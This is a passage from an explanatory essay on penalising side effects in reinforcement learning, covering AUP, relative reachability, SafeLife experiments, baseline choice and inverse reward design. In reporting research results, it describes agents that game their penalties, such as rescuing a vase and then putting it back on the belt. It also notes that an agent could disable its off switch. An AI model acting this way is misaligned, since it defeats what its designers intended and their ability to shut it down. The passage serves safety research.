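R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. The fraction is the change in the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing, as a share of what it could achieve for all these goals. The weight λ sets how much that change matters.

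In one of the test grids, a crate stands between the agent and a goal worth 1. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. Suppose a safer route pushes the crate aside and takes two more steps. Suppose also that there are two other goals, worth 8 and 12 if the agent does nothing, for a total of 20. Pushing the crate into the corner reduces the first goal's value from 8 to 0, a change of 8/20, or 0.4. Pushing it aside reduces each value by 1, a change of 2/20, or 0.1.

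Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the other goals at all. The fraction is then 1, and the goal is worth only 1 − λ. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, and ignoring the small penalties for ordinary moves, the totals are roughly:

| λ | Crate into the corner | Safer route | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0 |
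| 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0 |

The agent ignores the side effect at the lowest weight, avoids it at the middle weight and does nothing at the highest. In the experiments, side effects also returned when λ was small, and the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1.

The other goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in the crate grid. A crate stuck in a corner makes many possible goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer forgot.

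The formula also penalises increases in ability. Otherwise, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on helps it pursue almost any goal. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that such a penalty can also discourage useful changes. It might discourage a server agent from adding capacity, for example.

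Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which measures how much less easily the agent can reach each possible state, on average, than under a baseline such as doing nothing. Suppose the agent could still reach 100 arrangements of a room if it did nothing. If pushing the crate into the corner rules out 40 of them, the penalty is 0.4. If pushing it aside rules out 5, the penalty is 0.05. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state. It gives both moves the maximum penalty, and treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred.

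### What the SafeLife experiments found

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a larger test in *SafeLife 1.0*. Its grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns a reward for creating or removing certain patterns. Damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect the reward, but the test measures the damage.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The results on levels without random changes were as follows, with both measures given as a share of their maximum:

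| λ | Creation, task score | Creation, side effects | Removal, task score | Removal, side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In the creation task, a penalty weight of 1 cut side effects by 40% and the task score by an eighth. At higher weights, the task score fell much faster. In a third task, where the agent only had to find an exit, even a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

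Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes further tests on harder levels in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*. The combined score awards up to 75 points for the task and up to 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side-effect score. An agent that earns half the task reward, uses 800 of its 1,000 steps and has a side-effect score of 0.25 gets 37.5 + 5 − 50 = −7.5. An agent that does nothing gets zero, and every agent in the creation task scored below that.

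In the removal task, changing the weight had little effect until it reached about 0.35. Performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell only afterwards, so no intermediate weight gave both a good task score and low side effects.

For the exit task, the researchers varied both the discount factor and the penalty weight λ. They had expected a higher discount factor to help agents find distant exits, but it had little effect on the combined score, while λ had a much larger one. Heavier penalties tended to reduce the damage, unlike in Wainwright and Eckersley's tests. However, no agent reliably learned to walk through patterns that grow back instead of fragile ones.

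AUP did better than the simple penalty on some SafeLife tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single other goal, which software generated from images of the grid. In a creation task with random changes, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In an easy removal task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and in a more crowded creation task it earned less reward than the ordinary agent.

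The agent became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. A λ of 0.67 had worked well in the crate experiments, but the two versions scale the penalty differently, so a designer can't reuse a value of λ from one in the other.

### The choice of baseline

All these penalties compare the world with a baseline, and each baseline can encourage bad behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be irreversible, although removing it did nothing for the agent's task. With this baseline, an agent managing servers might block a colleague's planned upgrade.

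SafeLife agents had the same problem in levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random. In the removal task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of these random patterns from 0.09 to 0.91 because the agent destroyed new cells to restore the starting state.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt. A repair agent might similarly fix a server and then let it fail again.

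AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids both problems in these grids. Some harm comes later, as when the agent puts a vase on the belt, so the comparison has to look several steps ahead. This baseline also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the agent may take its hands off the wheel because that looks least disruptive. An agent halfway through moving a database faces the same problem.

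A better baseline for such cases might be handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal that measures an agent against one that always delegates to a human. The server agent's baseline could then be what an engineer would normally do, which someone would have to predict.

### The cost of tuning λ

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for each design, training the agent for 10,000 episodes with each weight. They kept the weight that scored best on a measure that included side effects and was hidden from the agent. The designer therefore does not have to write side effects into the reward, but still has to measure them to choose the weight. Trying bad weights on a live service could cause real outages.

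Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting low, but the sudden change in the SafeLife removal task shows that the first useful setting may already be harmful. AUP agents can also make damaging mistakes during training, before they learn what to avoid. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists choosing the weight, the baseline and the measure of change as three unsolved practical difficulties.

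*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The operator can then set this limit instead of the weight, but still has to define which outcomes are undesirable and detect them.

### Treating the weights as evidence

*Inverse reward design* takes a different approach, in which the written reward is evidence of what the designer wanted, not a complete definition. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

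P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward in training)

The agent infers from the written weights which true weights could explain them. A higher β means that it places more trust in the designer when it does this.

In the main example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets about lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in testing, so the weight the designer wrote is no evidence of how the robot should treat lava. The robot samples many plausible sets of weights and picks the route whose worst score across those sets is highest, which goes around the lava. The method avoided lava reliably in simple tests, but did less well when a classifier had already sorted all terrain, including lava, into the types the designer knew about.

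The same reasoning applies to the outage alerts. If the agent couldn't change the alert delay during testing, alerts and outages always matched, and the designer might have meant to penalise either. With a weight of 10, the total penalties are:

| Choice | If alerts matter | If outages matter | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add spare servers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
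| Lengthen the alert delay | 35 | 105 | 105 |
| Do both | 57 | 85 | 85 |

A cautious agent adds the servers and leaves the alerts alone, which no penalty weight achieved before. The agent has to be cautious for this to work, because one that averaged the two columns would still lengthen the delay, which has a lower average (70) than adding the servers (80).

The method relies on the written reward in every situation the designer tested, so it can't correct an outage penalty that was already too low there. It also works only if the true reward is close to one the agent considers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only weighted sums of measured features. The agent avoids good surprises as well as dangerous ones, so it might reject a new type of server that would prevent most outages. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a related idea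 during training by making the agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will eventually use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Agents may need to be trained specifically to do this. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers trained language models partly on examples of what not to do, then gave them tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the models learned to ask, and the researchers conclude that models need examples of asking.
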